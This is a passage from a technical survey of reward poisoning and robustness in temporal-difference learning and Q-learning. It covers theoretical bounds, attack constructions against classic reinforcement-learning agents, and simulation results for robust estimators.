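Plain TD(0) with this cap therefore also limits the bias to order √ε. In the stronger version of the two-process example, the cap is about 5 and the bound on the bias is 1.015, while no method can guarantee an error below 1.01. The capped learner requires ε and a limit on the size of typical rewards, as Robust-TD does, but it doesn't need stored history or the mixing time, and its bound on the values does not depend on K or ω. The bound assumes that the adversary's false rewards have a fixed distribution in each state, and it applies only to the values the learner converges to, not to how fast it converges.

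A cap centred on zero works badly when mean rewards are large compared with their noise. If every reward is close to 100 and varies by about 1, σ is about 100. At ε = 0.01, the bound then allows a mean shift of 11, although the unavoidable shift is only about 0.1. Robust-TD's guarantee has the same weakness, because σ₁ is at least as large as the limit on the mean rewards.

Rare large rewards are difficult for any method. The earlier example state gives a reward of 1,000 on one visit in 1,000. Its average squared reward is 1,000, so σ is about 32, and at ε = 0.01 the cap is about 158. Even without false rewards, this cap lowers the mean from 1 to 0.16. Raising the cap to 1,000 would preserve the true mean, but the adversary could then fabricate the 1,000 reward ten times as often as it really occurs.

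### Heavy tails without an adversary

Heavy-tailed rewards cause problems for TD learning even when every reward is true. In *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023) give as examples the running times of programs that solve logic problems and transmission times in wireless networks, both of which can have infinite variance. They simulated a process with 64 states and heavy-tailed rewards. The average error of ordinary TD learning did not shrink and sometimes grew, even though they used small steps, averaged the weights, and projected the weight vector back whenever it grew too long.

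Their remedy is also called "Robust TD learning", but it is a different algorithm from Maity and Mitra's. At step t, the learner skips any update whose length exceeds a radius b_t. The radius grows in proportion to t^(1/(1+p)), where 1 + p is the order of the highest moment of the rewards known to be finite. With p = 1, which requires a finite variance, it grows as the square root of t. The small radius at the start keeps extreme rewards from distorting the estimates. As the radius grows, the learner skips fewer of these rewards, so the bias from skipping them disappears.

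Cayci and Eryilmaz proved that with independent samples the mean squared error of the values falls at least as fast as T^(−p/(1+p)), or almost as fast as T^(−p) if no features are redundant. Convergence can be slow when the tails are heavy. At p = 0.3, reducing the first bound by a factor of ten takes more than 20,000 times as many steps. The proof assumes that the features can represent the true values exactly. If they can't, the bound includes an additional approximation error. The proof also relies on projecting the weights after every update. Maity and Mitra's guarantee for Robust-TD requires neither exact representation nor projection, but it requires a finite variance.

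The growing radius makes the method accurate when there is no adversary but unsafe when there is one. In the two-state example with a projection radius of 10, Cayci and Eryilmaz's formula for p = 1 gives b_t = 21√t. From step 30 on, this is wide enough to admit every false reward in the swap attack, and the learner eventually swaps the two values, just as TD(0) does. An adversary who knows the schedule can do more damage by keeping each false reward just small enough to pass. After a million steps, the radius is 21,000, so falsifying 1% of the rewards can shift the observed mean by about 210, and only the projection still limits the estimates. To resist false rewards, the radius would have to stop growing at a level of order σ/√ε, which would leave a bias of order √ε.

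## Theory: when biased values change decisions

A wrong value estimate does harm only when someone uses it to choose an action. Suppose a controller chooses the next state of the two-state process at every step and always picks the one with the higher estimate. With the true values of 5.5 and 4.5, it always enters state 1 and gets a reward of 1 each time, for a discounted total of 10. After the swap attack, each estimate is off by only 1, but the controller always enters state 2 and earns nothing.

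A much larger error can be harmless if it is the same in every state, because choices depend on differences between values. An adversary who reports a reward of 1,000 on 1% of steps, regardless of the state, raises both estimates by about 100, but state 1 still ranks first and the controller still earns 10.

Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the agent's decisions unchanged only if the process never ends. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 can finish a task, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or wait, which gives 0. If an adversary adds 0.2 to every reward, finishing at once is worth 1.2, but waiting forever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so the agent learns never to finish.

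### Q-learning and the reversed choice

TD(0) evaluates a fixed policy, so somebody else has to act on its estimates. Q-learning makes the choice part of the learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

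where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. This is the TD(0) update for a lookup table, except that the value of the next state is the estimate for its best-looking action. With true rewards, suitable step sizes and enough exploration, the estimates converge to the optimal action values Q*, and the agent can then take the highest-valued action in every state.

If every estimate is within e of Q*, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best action, because the learner can overrate the first by at most e and underrate the second by at most e. The agent therefore chooses correctly whenever the best action is more than 2e better than every other. Even if the agent loses 2e at every step, its total discounted loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ).

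Maity and Mitra (2024) proved two theorems about Q-learning when the learner sees every state-action pair in each round. In the first, they showed that Q-learning under Huber contamination converges with probability 1 to the optimal action values of a process with the same transitions and the average observed rewards. Unlike the TD(0) limit, this limit is not linear in the rewards, because changing a reward can change which action is best in later states.

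By the second theorem, the distance between this limit and Q* can be arbitrarily large, however small ε is. The proof is an example with five states. In state 1, the agent goes left for a reward of d or right for a reward of −d. Either way, it moves with probability p to a state that gives a reward of 1 per visit, and otherwise to a state that gives 0 forever. At each step in a rewarding state, it stays there with probability p and otherwise moves to a state that gives 0 forever. The expected discounted future reward is therefore β = γp/(1 − γp) after either action, so the optimal action values are d + β for left and −d + β for right.

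The adversary falsifies rewards only in state 1. With probability ε, it reports −C for going left and C for going right, where

C = ((2 − ε)d + κ)/ε

and κ is any positive number that the adversary likes. With d = 1, κ = 1 and ε = 0.01, C is 2.99/0.01 = 299. The average observed reward for going left is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 299 = −2, and for going right it is 2. Both action values are off by 3, and the learner now prefers to go right. In general the error is 2d + κ, which has no upper limit because κ has none.

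The example also shows that the size of the error is only loosely related to the harm. The table varies the false rewards at ε = 0.01, and its last column gives the true reward the agent forgoes by following its estimates.

| False reward, left | False reward, right | Average observed, left | Average observed, right | Largest value error | Preferred action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1 | −1 | 0 | left | 0 |
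| −100 | 100 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 | right | 2 |
| −299 | 299 | −2 | 2 | 3 | right | 2 |
| −1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | −9,999.01 | 9,999.01 | 10,000.01 | right | 2 |
| 299 | 299 | 3.98 | 2 | 3 | left | 0 |

Any C above 99 reverses the choice, and increasing C further does no additional damage. The error in the last row is as large as in the third, but it has the same sign and nearly the same size for both actions, so the agent still goes left.

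An unlimited Huber adversary can make tabular Q-learning learn any policy in any environment. It can do this by choosing false rewards that bring the average observed reward to 1 for every action in the target policy and to 0 for every other action. Following the target policy then appears to give the highest possible reward at every step.

### A cap on each change

Zhang and colleagues proved that if an attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, the Q-learning estimates eventually stay within Δ/(1 − γ) of Q*. The bound follows from comparing the attacked learner with two others that go through the same states and actions. One receives the true reward plus Δ at every step, and the other receives the true reward minus Δ. A higher reward never lowers a later estimate, so the attacked learner's estimates always lie between those of the other two, which converge to Q* + Δ/(1 − γ) and Q* −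 Δ/(1 − γ). The argument covers adaptive attacks, including those that keep the estimates from converging.

An attacker can therefore reverse the order of two actions only if 2Δ/(1 − γ) is at least the gap between their values. This gives two thresholds below which attacks fail. Zhang and colleagues also constructed an attack that works above a third threshold. They calculated all three for a row of five states, in which each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 1. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end.

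| Threshold | Formula | What it guarantees | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | (1 − γ)/2 × smallest lead of a best action over the runner-up in any state | Below it, the agent learns the optimal policy | 0.0069 |
| Δ₂ | (1 − γ)/2 × largest lead that the target policy must overturn | Below it, the attacker cannot enforce the whole target policy | 0.0069 |
| Δ₃ | (1 + γ)/2 × largest lead that the target policy must overturn | Above it, the attacker can enforce the target policy | 0.132 |

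An attacker with a cap between Δ₁ and Δ₂ may still spoil some of the agent's decisions, just not all the ones it wanted.

The attack that works when Δ exceeds Δ₃ inverts the Bellman equation, as the attack on TD(0) does. The attacker starts from Q*, raises the values of the target actions by Δ/(1 + γ), lowers those of the competing actions by the same amount, and computes the rewards that would make these values correct. No reward changes by more than Δ, because the action's own value contributes at most Δ/(1 + γ) to the change and the discounted value of the next state contributes at most γΔ/(1 + γ). The values of the target actions then exceed those of the competing actions by at least 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.07 in the five-state row when Δ = 0.2.

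The ratio of Δ₃ to Δ₂ is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 at γ = 0.9. The theory doesn't cover caps between Δ₂ and Δ₃, but at least part of that range is unsafe, because attacks on the five-state row also succeeded with a cap of 0.1 in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

These thresholds also apply to rare corruption, because Q-learning's limit depends only on average rewards. A Huber adversary whose fixed false rewards differ from the true ones by at most B shifts each average by at most εB. At ε = 0.01, Q-learning therefore still learns the optimal policy in the five-state row if B is below 0.69, while an adversary with B above 13.2 can impose the target policy.

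Zhang and colleagues suggest defending against such attacks by designing rewards so that good actions beat bad ones by a wide margin. Multiplying all rewards by ten widens every margin tenfold, but this helps only if the attacker's cap stays the same. If the cap is set by the range of valid rewards, it grows tenfold too.

The thresholds also don't account for how long an attack takes. A non-adaptive attack can't succeed until the agent's random exploration has covered every action in every state, which can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states. An attacker who sees the learner's current estimates can steer the agent to the target states one by one. If there are few target states, the time grows only polynomially, but the attacker needs a higher cap. In the five-state row, the non-adaptive attack with a cap of 0.2 left the target policy unlearned for about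 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. An adaptive attack with a cap of 1 cut this to about 30.

### A cap on the total

An attacker can get by with much less falsification by changing rewards only when the learner takes an action the attacker doesn't want. Rangi and colleagues explain that a successful attack makes the learner take the target actions almost all the time, so falsifying their rewards would require changes whose total grows in proportion to training time. If the attacker instead makes every other action look worse, the learner soon stops trying those actions, and few rewards are left to falsify.

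This attack works on "no-regret" learners, whose total shortfall compared with the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes T. Suppose a learner's shortfall in observed rewards is √T, and the false rewards make each deviation from the target policy look 0.1 worse than following it. The learner can deviate at most √T/0.1 times, which is 1,000 times in 10,000 episodes and 10,000 times in a million. The attacker therefore has to falsify at most 10% of the episodes in the first case and 1% in the second.

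*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) formally defined this idea for bandits, which are problems with a single state and several actions. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extended the definition to processes with many states. An environment is attackable for a given target policy if, for any no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow that policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes while changing the rewards by a total amount that grows more slowly than T.

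If false rewards are unbounded, an attacker can make the learner adopt any policy. Rangi and colleagues proved that this is no longer true when false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, like the true ones, and the attacker does not change the rewards for target actions. Consider a task with two-step episodes. In the first step, the target action gives 0.5 and leads to a poor state 90% of the time and a rich state 10% of the time, while an alternative action always leads to the rich state. In the second step, the target policy earns 0.1 in the poor state or 1 in the rich one, so its average total is 0.5 + 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.69. Even if the attacker reports 0 for the alternative action, a learner that takes it still earns 1 in the second step, which is more than 0.69.

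The attacker cannot hide the reward in the rich state with only a few false reports, because the target policy collects it there in a tenth of all episodes. Hiding it only after the alternative action doesn't help against a learner that keeps one estimate for the rich state, since those visits would be too few to lower the average reward there. If negative rewards were possible, reporting −1 for the alternative action would be enough for the attack to succeed.

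An attacker who can also replace the learner's actions doesn't need negative rewards. Whenever the learner picks the alternative, the attacker carries out the target action and reports a reward of 0. The alternative then appears to be worth only 0.19. Rangi and colleagues proved that this combination can impose any policy with total manipulation of order √T, with no knowledge of the environment. They also proved that no attack can do better against every learner. Their bound on the total manipulation is inversely proportional to the smallest mean reward of any target action, because that reward is the only difference between the target action and the others.

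### A test for attackable environments

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found a calculation that decides whether an environment is attackable. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a short vector of features for each state-action pair, of which a lookup table is again a special case. The attacker looks for false reward parameters that put the target policy as far ahead as possible. Call the largest achievable lead g*. The search has to respect these conditions:

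- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action must beat every other action by at least g*, counting all later rewards in the episode.
- The rewards of the target actions in those states must stay the same.
- The vector of reward parameters must not exceed a fixed length, which keeps the false rewards bounded.

This is a convex quadratic program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. The environment is attackable exactly when g* is positive. In the two-step example, g* is −0.31 if false rewards must stay between 0 and 1. The limit on the length of the parameter vector is looser. With a lookup table, it would allow a false reward of −0.5 for the alternative action, which makes g* positive.

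Shared features can make an environment resistant to false rewards even when the learner has no defence. Suppose there is one state and one feature, equal to 0.5 for the target action and 1 for the alternative. The true reward is 0.6 times the feature, so the target gives 0.3 and the alternative gives 0.6. The learner estimates the factor of 0.6 by least squares. If the attacker leaves the target's rewards unchanged, each one is evidence that the factor is 0.6, and therefore that the alternative gives 0.6. False reports of 0 for the alternative lower the estimated factor, but the target's true rewards raise it again, and the alternative looks better as long as the estimate is positive.

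The attacker can make the target look better only by turning the estimated factor negative. This requires the false rewards for the alternative to sum to less than −0.15 times the number of times the learner has taken the target action. To make the learner take the target action almost always, the attacker must therefore use false rewards whose total size grows in proportion to T.

The proof for the general case follows the same reasoning. It uses LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that fits a linear model and adds a bonus to actions whose values are uncertain. Suppose an attack with little total corruption made this learner follow the target policy almost always. The learner would then have accurate estimates of everything the target policy encounters, and its other estimates would amount to a set of false reward parameters with g* of at least zero. If the test gives a negative g*, no such parameters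 exist, so no such attack is possible. When g* is exactly zero, the argument covers only attacks of the form the test considers.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call environments that fail the test "intrinsically robust", but the theorem is weaker than that name suggests. An environment counts as attackable only if attacks succeed against every no-regret learner, so it counts as robust if they fail against even one. The protection depends on both the environment and the learner's features. In the one-feature example, a learner that kept a separate estimate for each action would soon have a false estimate for the alternative and stop choosing it.

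An attacker who doesn't know the environment has to learn about it first, which requires more corruption of the rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe a two-stage attack over T episodes. For about the first √T episodes, the attacker steers the learner toward the target policy and gathers data. It then uses those data to calculate fixed penalties for other actions. Under several assumptions about the features and the learner, the total corruption is of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. For a million episodes, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, while √T is 1,000.

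### Why TD(0) has no resistant environments

Some environments resist attacks on a learner's policy, yet in every environment an adversary can move TD(0) to any estimate the learner's features can express. These results are compatible because they allow the adversary different amounts of corruption. With a fixed corruption fraction ε, total corruption grows in proportion to T, while resistance means only that an attack cannot succeed if its total corruption grows more slowly than T.

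The one-feature example is resistant, but a Huber adversary with ε = 0.01 can still make the learner prefer the target action, for example by aiming for an estimated factor of −0.1. This requires average observed rewards of −0.05 for the target and −0.1 for the alternative, so the false rewards are −34.7 and −69.4. The adversary changes the reward by an average of 0.35 each time the learner uses the target action, or by a total of about 3,500 over 10,000 steps.

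An attacker can induce a particular policy more easily than a particular value function, because many different sets of values lead to the same choices. The attacker also benefits when the learner uses its value estimates to choose actions, because the learner then stops collecting the true rewards that would correct those estimates. A TD(0) learner with a fixed policy keeps collecting them.

| Learner | Limit on the adversary | Growth of total cost | What the adversary can impose |
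|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0), fixed policy | Falsifies a fraction ε, any size | Proportional to T | Any values the features can express |
| Q-learning, lookup table | Falsifies a fraction ε, any size | Proportional to T | Any policy |
| Q-learning, lookup table | Changes each reward by at most Δ | At most ΔT | The target policy if Δ > Δ₃, not if Δ < Δ₂ |
| Any no-regret learner | Total cost, unbounded rewards | About √T | Any policy |
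| Any no-regret learner, linear features | Total cost, bounded rewards | Slower than T | The target policy if g* > 0 |

### What robust Q-learning guarantees

Maity and Mitra's robust versions of Q-learning use a trimmed mean of past rewards for each state-action pair. One version receives a reward for every pair in each round, so even under strong contamination the adversary can never falsify more than a fraction ε of any pair's history. For this version, their 2024 paper shows that after a long run, the largest error remaining in any action value is, with high probability, at most of order r√ε/(1 − γ), where r is the largest possible true reward. The bound holds under strong contamination for ε below 1/16.

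Real agents usually see one state and one action at a time, and they visit some pairs rarely. For this case, Maity and Mitra proved in 2025 that under Huber contamination the remaining error is at most of order

σ√ε / (ν(1 − γ))

where ν is the share of steps that the learner spends on the least-visited pair and σ is a limit on both the mean rewards and their standard deviation. Their lower bound for Q-learning has the same form as the one for TD learning, √ε/(1 − γ) times the standard deviation, and does not contain ν. With 100 equally visited pairs, ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, and ignoring constant factors, the guarantee allows an error of 100 while the lower bound is 1. If mean rewards are at most 1, no action value can exceed 10, so a guarantee of 100 is worthless.

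In July 2026, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* removed the factor of 1/ν. When only rewards are false, its bound on the remaining error is of order σ√ε/(1 − γ), which matches the lower bound. In this bound, σ is now just a limit on the standard deviation.

The earlier method updates one estimate after every step, using a single observed next state, which makes each update noisy. The batched method divides the run into long epochs and keeps all its estimates fixed during each one. At the end of an epoch, it computes a trimmed mean of the rewards and a capped average of the next-state values for every pair, then updates the whole table at once. Averaging over an epoch removes most of the noise before each update. The method updates the table only about 2 log T/(1 − γ) times.

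Rare visits still slow the learner. The part of the error that shrinks with time is proportional to 1/√ν, an improvement on 1/ν^(3/2) in the 2025 guarantee. Each epoch must also be long enough to include many visits to every pair. With 100 equally visited pairs, γ = 0.9 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires a run of about 64 million steps, in which the learner updates its table 360 times.

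The batched method also tolerates false reports of the next state. If a fraction ε of those reports are false, they add an error of order ε/(1 − γ)² times the limit on rewards. This error is proportional to ε instead of √ε because the value estimates have a known range, so the learner can cap them. At ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, false rewards and false next states contribute about equally to the error, again ignoring constants.

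No such guarantee is possible under strong contamination, because the adversary can falsify every reward for a pair that accounts for less than a fraction ε of steps.

Even against a Huber adversary, the unavoidable error can force a wrong decision. In the stronger version of the two processes that no method can tell apart, the values are 1.01 and −1.01. If an agent must choose between entering the process and taking an alternative worth 0, it loses 1.01 by entering the bad process and forgoes 1.01 by declining the good one.

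## Simulations and data experiments on poisoned value estimates

Published experiments on poisoned value estimates mostly agree with the theory, but many use false rewards so large that a simple range check would catch them.

### TD(0) in a 100-state process

Maity and Mitra illustrated their theorem on a process with 100 states, 10 features and a discount factor of 0.5. They drew each state's true reward at random between 0 and 5 and added no noise. The adversary injected a signal of 100/ε = 100,000 at each step with probability ε = 0.001. They ran ten trials and averaged the squared distance between the learned weights and the clean limit θ*.

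This error oscillated widely with a constant step size of 0.1 and settled far above zero with a step size of 1/t. Both results match the theory's predictions.

This attack is large even though ε is small. The mean shift is 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 in every state, which would raise every estimate in a lookup table by 100/(1 − 0.5) = 200, while no true value can exceed 10. With only 10 features, the learner may not be able to represent the whole shift, but it has no other protection. Replacing every reward above 5 with 5 would reduce the largest possible bias in a lookup table from 200 to 0.01.

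The oscillations with a constant step size probably reflect fluctuation more than bias. In a one-state process with the same discount factor, step size and attack, each false reward raises the estimate by 10,000. Half of that increase decays within about 14 steps, and false rewards arrive about 1,000 steps apart on average. The estimate is therefore within 1 of the true value about 83% of the time. The spikes make its average 200 too high, but its standard deviation is about 1,010, so bias accounts for only about 4% of the mean squared error.

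The run with a shrinking step size is closer to the theorem, but it doesn't test the formula for the corrupted limit. Maity and Mitra plot only the distance from the clean limit, which shows that the weights are wrong but not that they match the formula. They knew the transition probabilities and the false rewards, so they could also have plotted the distance from θ̃*.

A flat curve is also weak evidence of convergence here. Maity and Mitra assume that every state's feature vector has length at most 1. If the simulated features satisfy this, at least one component of the gap to the corrupted limit shrinks no faster than t^(−0.15) with a step size of 1/t. Halving that component takes about 100 times as many steps, so the error could look stable while the weights are still far from their limit.

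The adversary in this simulation sends the same signal in every state and does not aim for a particular set of values. The simulation also leaves out adversaries that keep false rewards within a plausible range, try to avoid detection or respond to the learner's current estimates.

### Robust-TD under the same attack

Maity and Mitra then tested Robust-TD, which replaces the reward term of the update with a median of averages of past data. They added normally distributed noise to the true rewards and kept the false signal at 100/ε.

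In the first set of runs, the noise had a variance of 1 and the corruption fraction ε varied. The error settled close to zero at every ε. Since the false signal was 100/ε, the false rewards became smaller as they became more frequent, and the mean shift stayed at 100. These runs therefore don't show what happens when false rewards grow at a fixed ε. Maity and Mitra conclude that the size of the false signal does not affect Robust-TD's error. Their theorem gives a bound that is independent of this size, but the simulation tests the conclusion only indirectly.

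In the second set, ε was 0.01, so the false signal was 10,000, and the noise variance was 1, 2.5 or 5. The error again settled near zero, but noisier rewards left a larger error. The median of means should behave this way, because false rewards shift the median further when the clean averages vary more.

A corruption fraction of 0.01 is within the median-of-means theorem's limit of about 0.021. However, the simulation avoids Robust-TD's known weakness with rarely visited states. With a lookup table for 100 equally visited states, the method would shrink every estimate toward 0, but this may not happen with ten features shared among 100 states.

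### A false cost in one state

Huang and Zhu used much smaller falsifications in their row of 20 states. The true costs rise from 1 at either end of the row to 10 in the middle. They simulated 100,000 steps and ran TD(0) and TD(1) on the same sequence of states. With true costs, both methods found a quadratic curve that fit the true values fairly well. When the attacker reported a cost of 20 instead of 1 at every visit to the last state, both curves were far from the true values.

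The false costs raise TD(0)'s limit for the last state by 54.5, about twice that state's true value of 26.4. Clipping costs to the true range would help much less than in the 100-state simulation. It would lower the false cost from 20 to 10 and the change in cost from 19 to 9, so almost half the bias would remain. The attacker makes up for the smaller lie by repeating it at every visit, so 5% of all reported costs are false.

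Huang and Zhu also generated 100 random falsifications and plotted TD(1)'s error against the size of each. The results agreed with their bound, which here is 10 times the visit-weighted norm of the change in costs, plus the error due to the features.

Random falsifications are a weak test of a worst-case bound because changes in different states partly cancel. If the changes are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical bias is about 3.4 times their norm. Increasing every cost by the same amount would produce a bias of 10 times the norm, the most the bound allows.

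### False rewards in a grid world

In *Online Estimation and Inference for Robust Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Tu and colleagues (2023) tested false rewards between these two extremes. They used FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which a character crosses an 8 × 8 grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The learner used four random features. False rewards were drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, and in a run of n observations each reward was false with probability 0, 1/n or 0.05/√n.

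The experiments compared 95% confidence intervals for the value of the starting state from plain TD learning and from a robust method, which uses a smoothed Huber loss to limit the influence of large temporal-difference errors. The robust method's intervals were narrower and contained the true value at a rate closer to 95%. Its advantage grew with the share of false rewards.

The highest share of false rewards, 0.05/√n, is 0.0005 in a run of 10,000 observations, or about five false rewards. They average 50 each, so they raise the mean reward by about 0.025. An episode lasts 38 observations on average and gives a total reward of at most 1, so the true mean reward is at most about 0.026. Five false rewards can therefore nearly double the average observed reward.

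At this rate, the bias and the width of an ordinary confidence interval both shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the run gets longer. The bias therefore stays about the same size relative to the interval, so more data do not make plain TD learning's intervals reliable.

Liu and colleagues found that the robust method's performance depends on the threshold at which it starts to limit errors, and that a high threshold does worse when there are more false rewards. They helped the method by using a threshold five times lower for the highest corruption rate than for the other two, but a learner under attack would not know the rate. With the settings they used, their guarantee for the confidence intervals also requires the share of false rewards to fall faster than n^(−2/3), and a share of 0.05/√n falls more slowly. A range check would again have helped, since about 99% of the false rewards exceed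 the largest true reward.

Liu and colleagues also applied both methods to hospital records covering 20,943 episodes of sepsis treatment, and the robust method again gave much narrower intervals. Nobody had falsified these rewards, but the final reward, which depended on whether the patient survived, was much larger than the others. *Robust Offline Reinforcement learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) also tested genuine but extreme rewards. In its policy evaluation experiments on stored data, methods based on the median of means were 1.5 to 30 times as accurate as ordinary ones, measured by root mean squared error. These results show that robust averages help with extreme rewards, but an adversary can choose values that are harder to recognise.

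### Much larger false rewards in Q-learning

The July 2026 paper *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* measured value errors in Q-learning under an even larger attack. Its grid world has 100 states, 40 actions, a discount factor of 0.5 and mean rewards of at most 10. The adversary replaced 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of rewards with −1,000,000 and the same share of reported next states with random ones. Plain Q-learning's errors, averaged over 100 runs, were large, while the batched robust method's estimates stayed close to the optimal action values. Further runs used a false reward of −100,000,000.

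The false rewards must have caused almost all the damage to plain Q-learning. At ε = 0.01, they lower every action value by about 20,000, while false next states alone could change a value by at most about 0.2. The table compares this attack with the two earlier ones. The value shifts are the formulas' predictions for a lookup table, averaged over states.

| Experiment | True mean rewards or costs | False reward or cost | Share falsified | Average mean shift | Average value shift | Largest possible true value |
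|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maity and Mitra, TD(0) | 0 to 5 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| Huang and Zhu, one state | 1 to 10 | 20 | 5% | 0.95 | 9.5 | 100 |
| *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning* | Up to 10 | −1,000,000 | 1% | −10,000 | −20,000 | 20 |

The robust method's theory does not cover some of its runs. One set used ε = 0.2, where the published formula for the trimmed mean gives a cutoff beyond the largest observation, so the simulation must have used different settings. The method updates its table at the end of each epoch, and another set of runs varied the epoch length from 1,000 to 10,000 steps. With 4,000 state-action pairs, even the longest epoch averages only 2.5 visits per pair, whereas the theorem requires hundreds. A trimmed mean of two or three rewards cannot reliably exclude a false one, so in those runs the method's final cap on each reward estimate probably provided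 much of the protection.

### Altered states in stored data

Hospitals and companies often want to estimate the value of a new policy before they try it, using records collected under an old one. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked five methods of making these estimates, using simulated cancer and HIV treatment and three control tasks. Their attacker can see all the data and knows the policy and the evaluation method. It calculates how strongly each record influences the estimate, then changes the most influential records by a limited amount.

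The attack can target rewards or states, but in every experiment Lobo and colleagues changed only the features of the recorded states. The changes were at most half the typical distance between two states. The table gives 95% confidence intervals over ten runs for the resulting error, expressed as a percentage of the original estimate.

| Method | Cancer | HIV | Grid world | Cart-pole | Mountain Car |
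|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | 0.9–1.0 | 343–441 | 95–98 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.7 | 0–0.1 | 0 | Below 0.1 | 100 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 9–11 | 1.4–2.4 | 97–98 | 4.5–41 billion | 98–100 |
| Consistent per-decision importance sampling | 0.5–0.6 | 0.1–0.2 | 0 | 0 | 47–99 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 3.4–3.7 | 140–893 | 26–27 | 0 | Below 0.1 |

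Bellman residual minimisation, the closest of these methods to TD(0), chooses weights that bring each estimate as close as possible to the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Importance sampling reweights the recorded rewards by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions, and doubly robust methods combine the two approaches. No method was safe in every task, and weighted importance sampling's estimates barely changed in four of the tasks but were off by 100% in Mountain Car.

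It is unclear how many records the attacker changed to produce these errors. Lobo and colleagues write in their introduction that altering 3% to 5% of the states caused an error above 340% in the HIV task, but they label the full set of results with a fraction of 1.0, which would mean that every record was altered. The smaller fraction is plausible because a separate HIV test with 5% of records altered gave an error of 334% for Bellman residual minimisation.

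These errors can't be compared with the mean-shift formula, because the rewards were all true. A false state instead changes the counterpart of the matrix Ā. Lobo and colleagues derived a formula for a reward's influence on Bellman residual minimisation but did not test it. The formula does not contain the reward itself, so doubling a change to a reward doubles its effect, as in TD(0).

In the cancer and HIV tasks, an attacker who chose only how to change randomly picked records, as under Huber contamination, did almost as much harm as one who also chose the records. When the changes were random too, the errors were insignificant.

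Unlike a reward of 100,000, these changes were hard to detect. Lobo and colleagues ran two standard anomaly detectors on data in which 5% of records were altered. In the cancer data for the doubly robust method, one detector flagged every altered record but also 26% of the genuine ones, so about five out of six flagged records were genuine. The other flagged 2% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones.

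## Experiments with agents that learn a policy

In simulations, false rewards also worsen the performance of agents that act on values learned by temporal differences. The clearest results come from Q-learning with a lookup table, whose update is closest to TD(0). Agents with neural networks also perform worse, but other parts of those agents may contribute to the drop.

### False rewards for one kind of event

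In their ICML 2026 paper on Q-learning, Maity and Mitra ran experiments in a grid world with 25 states, 10 actions, a discount factor of 0.7 and mean rewards of at most 10. An adversary added −10,000 to up to 1% of the rewards. Corrupting 1% of them lowers every action value by about 333 in the limit, although no true value can exceed about 33. Standard Q-learning had large errors, as expected. But the shift is the same for every state and action, so it would not change the agent's choices once the estimates had converged.

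Three other tests in the paper target the agent's choices by falsifying the reward for one kind of event. In FrozenLake, the grid task that Liu and colleagues also used, the adversary sometimes replaces the reward for reaching the goal with a penalty. In CliffWalking, where the agent walks along the edge of a cliff, the adversary sometimes replaces the penalty for falling off with a reward. In Taxi, where the agent takes passengers to their destinations, the adversary sometimes replaces the reward for a delivery with a penalty. The false rewards are powers of ten, up to a billion in FrozenLake, 100,000 in CliffWalking and a million in Taxi.

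The corruption fraction ε was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, but it applied only to those events. The shortest route in FrozenLake takes 14 steps, so even at ε = 0.3 only about 2% of all rewards could be false.

Q-learning converges to the best policy for the average observed rewards, so those averages predict when the agent will learn the wrong policy. The table lists them for ε = 0.1.

| Event | True mean reward | Average observed, false reward of size 10 | Size 100 | Size 1,000 |
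|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal in FrozenLake | 1 | −0.1 | −9.1 | −99.1 |
| Falling off the cliff in CliffWalking | −100 | −89 | −80 | 10 |
| Delivering a passenger in Taxi | 20 | 17 | 8 | −82 |

In FrozenLake, all other rewards average 0, so even the smallest false reward makes never reaching the goal look better. In CliffWalking, falling off looks rewarding only if the false reward exceeds 900. The outcome in Taxi depends on the discount factor, because every step without a delivery gives a reward of −1. Driving around forever therefore has a value of −10 at γ = 0.9 and −100 at γ = 0.99. An average delivery reward of −82 would stop the agent from making deliveries at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99.

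Maity and Mitra trained the agents for 80,000 or 90,000 episodes and averaged the results over 100 runs. They plot the results as curves but give no numbers for the loss. Standard Q-learning made significant errors in all three tasks, while the robust versions, which use a trimmed mean of past rewards, stayed close to the optimum. In CliffWalking, the robust version did not need a known limit on the true rewards.

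The rewards recorded during training are a poor measure of behaviour here, because an agent that keeps falling off the cliff can record a very high total when some of its falls earn false rewards. Maity and Mitra therefore paused the agent's learning at intervals, let it take its highest-valued action at every step, and counted only true rewards. The best possible score on this test is −13, because the shortest safe route takes 13 steps and each step loses one point.

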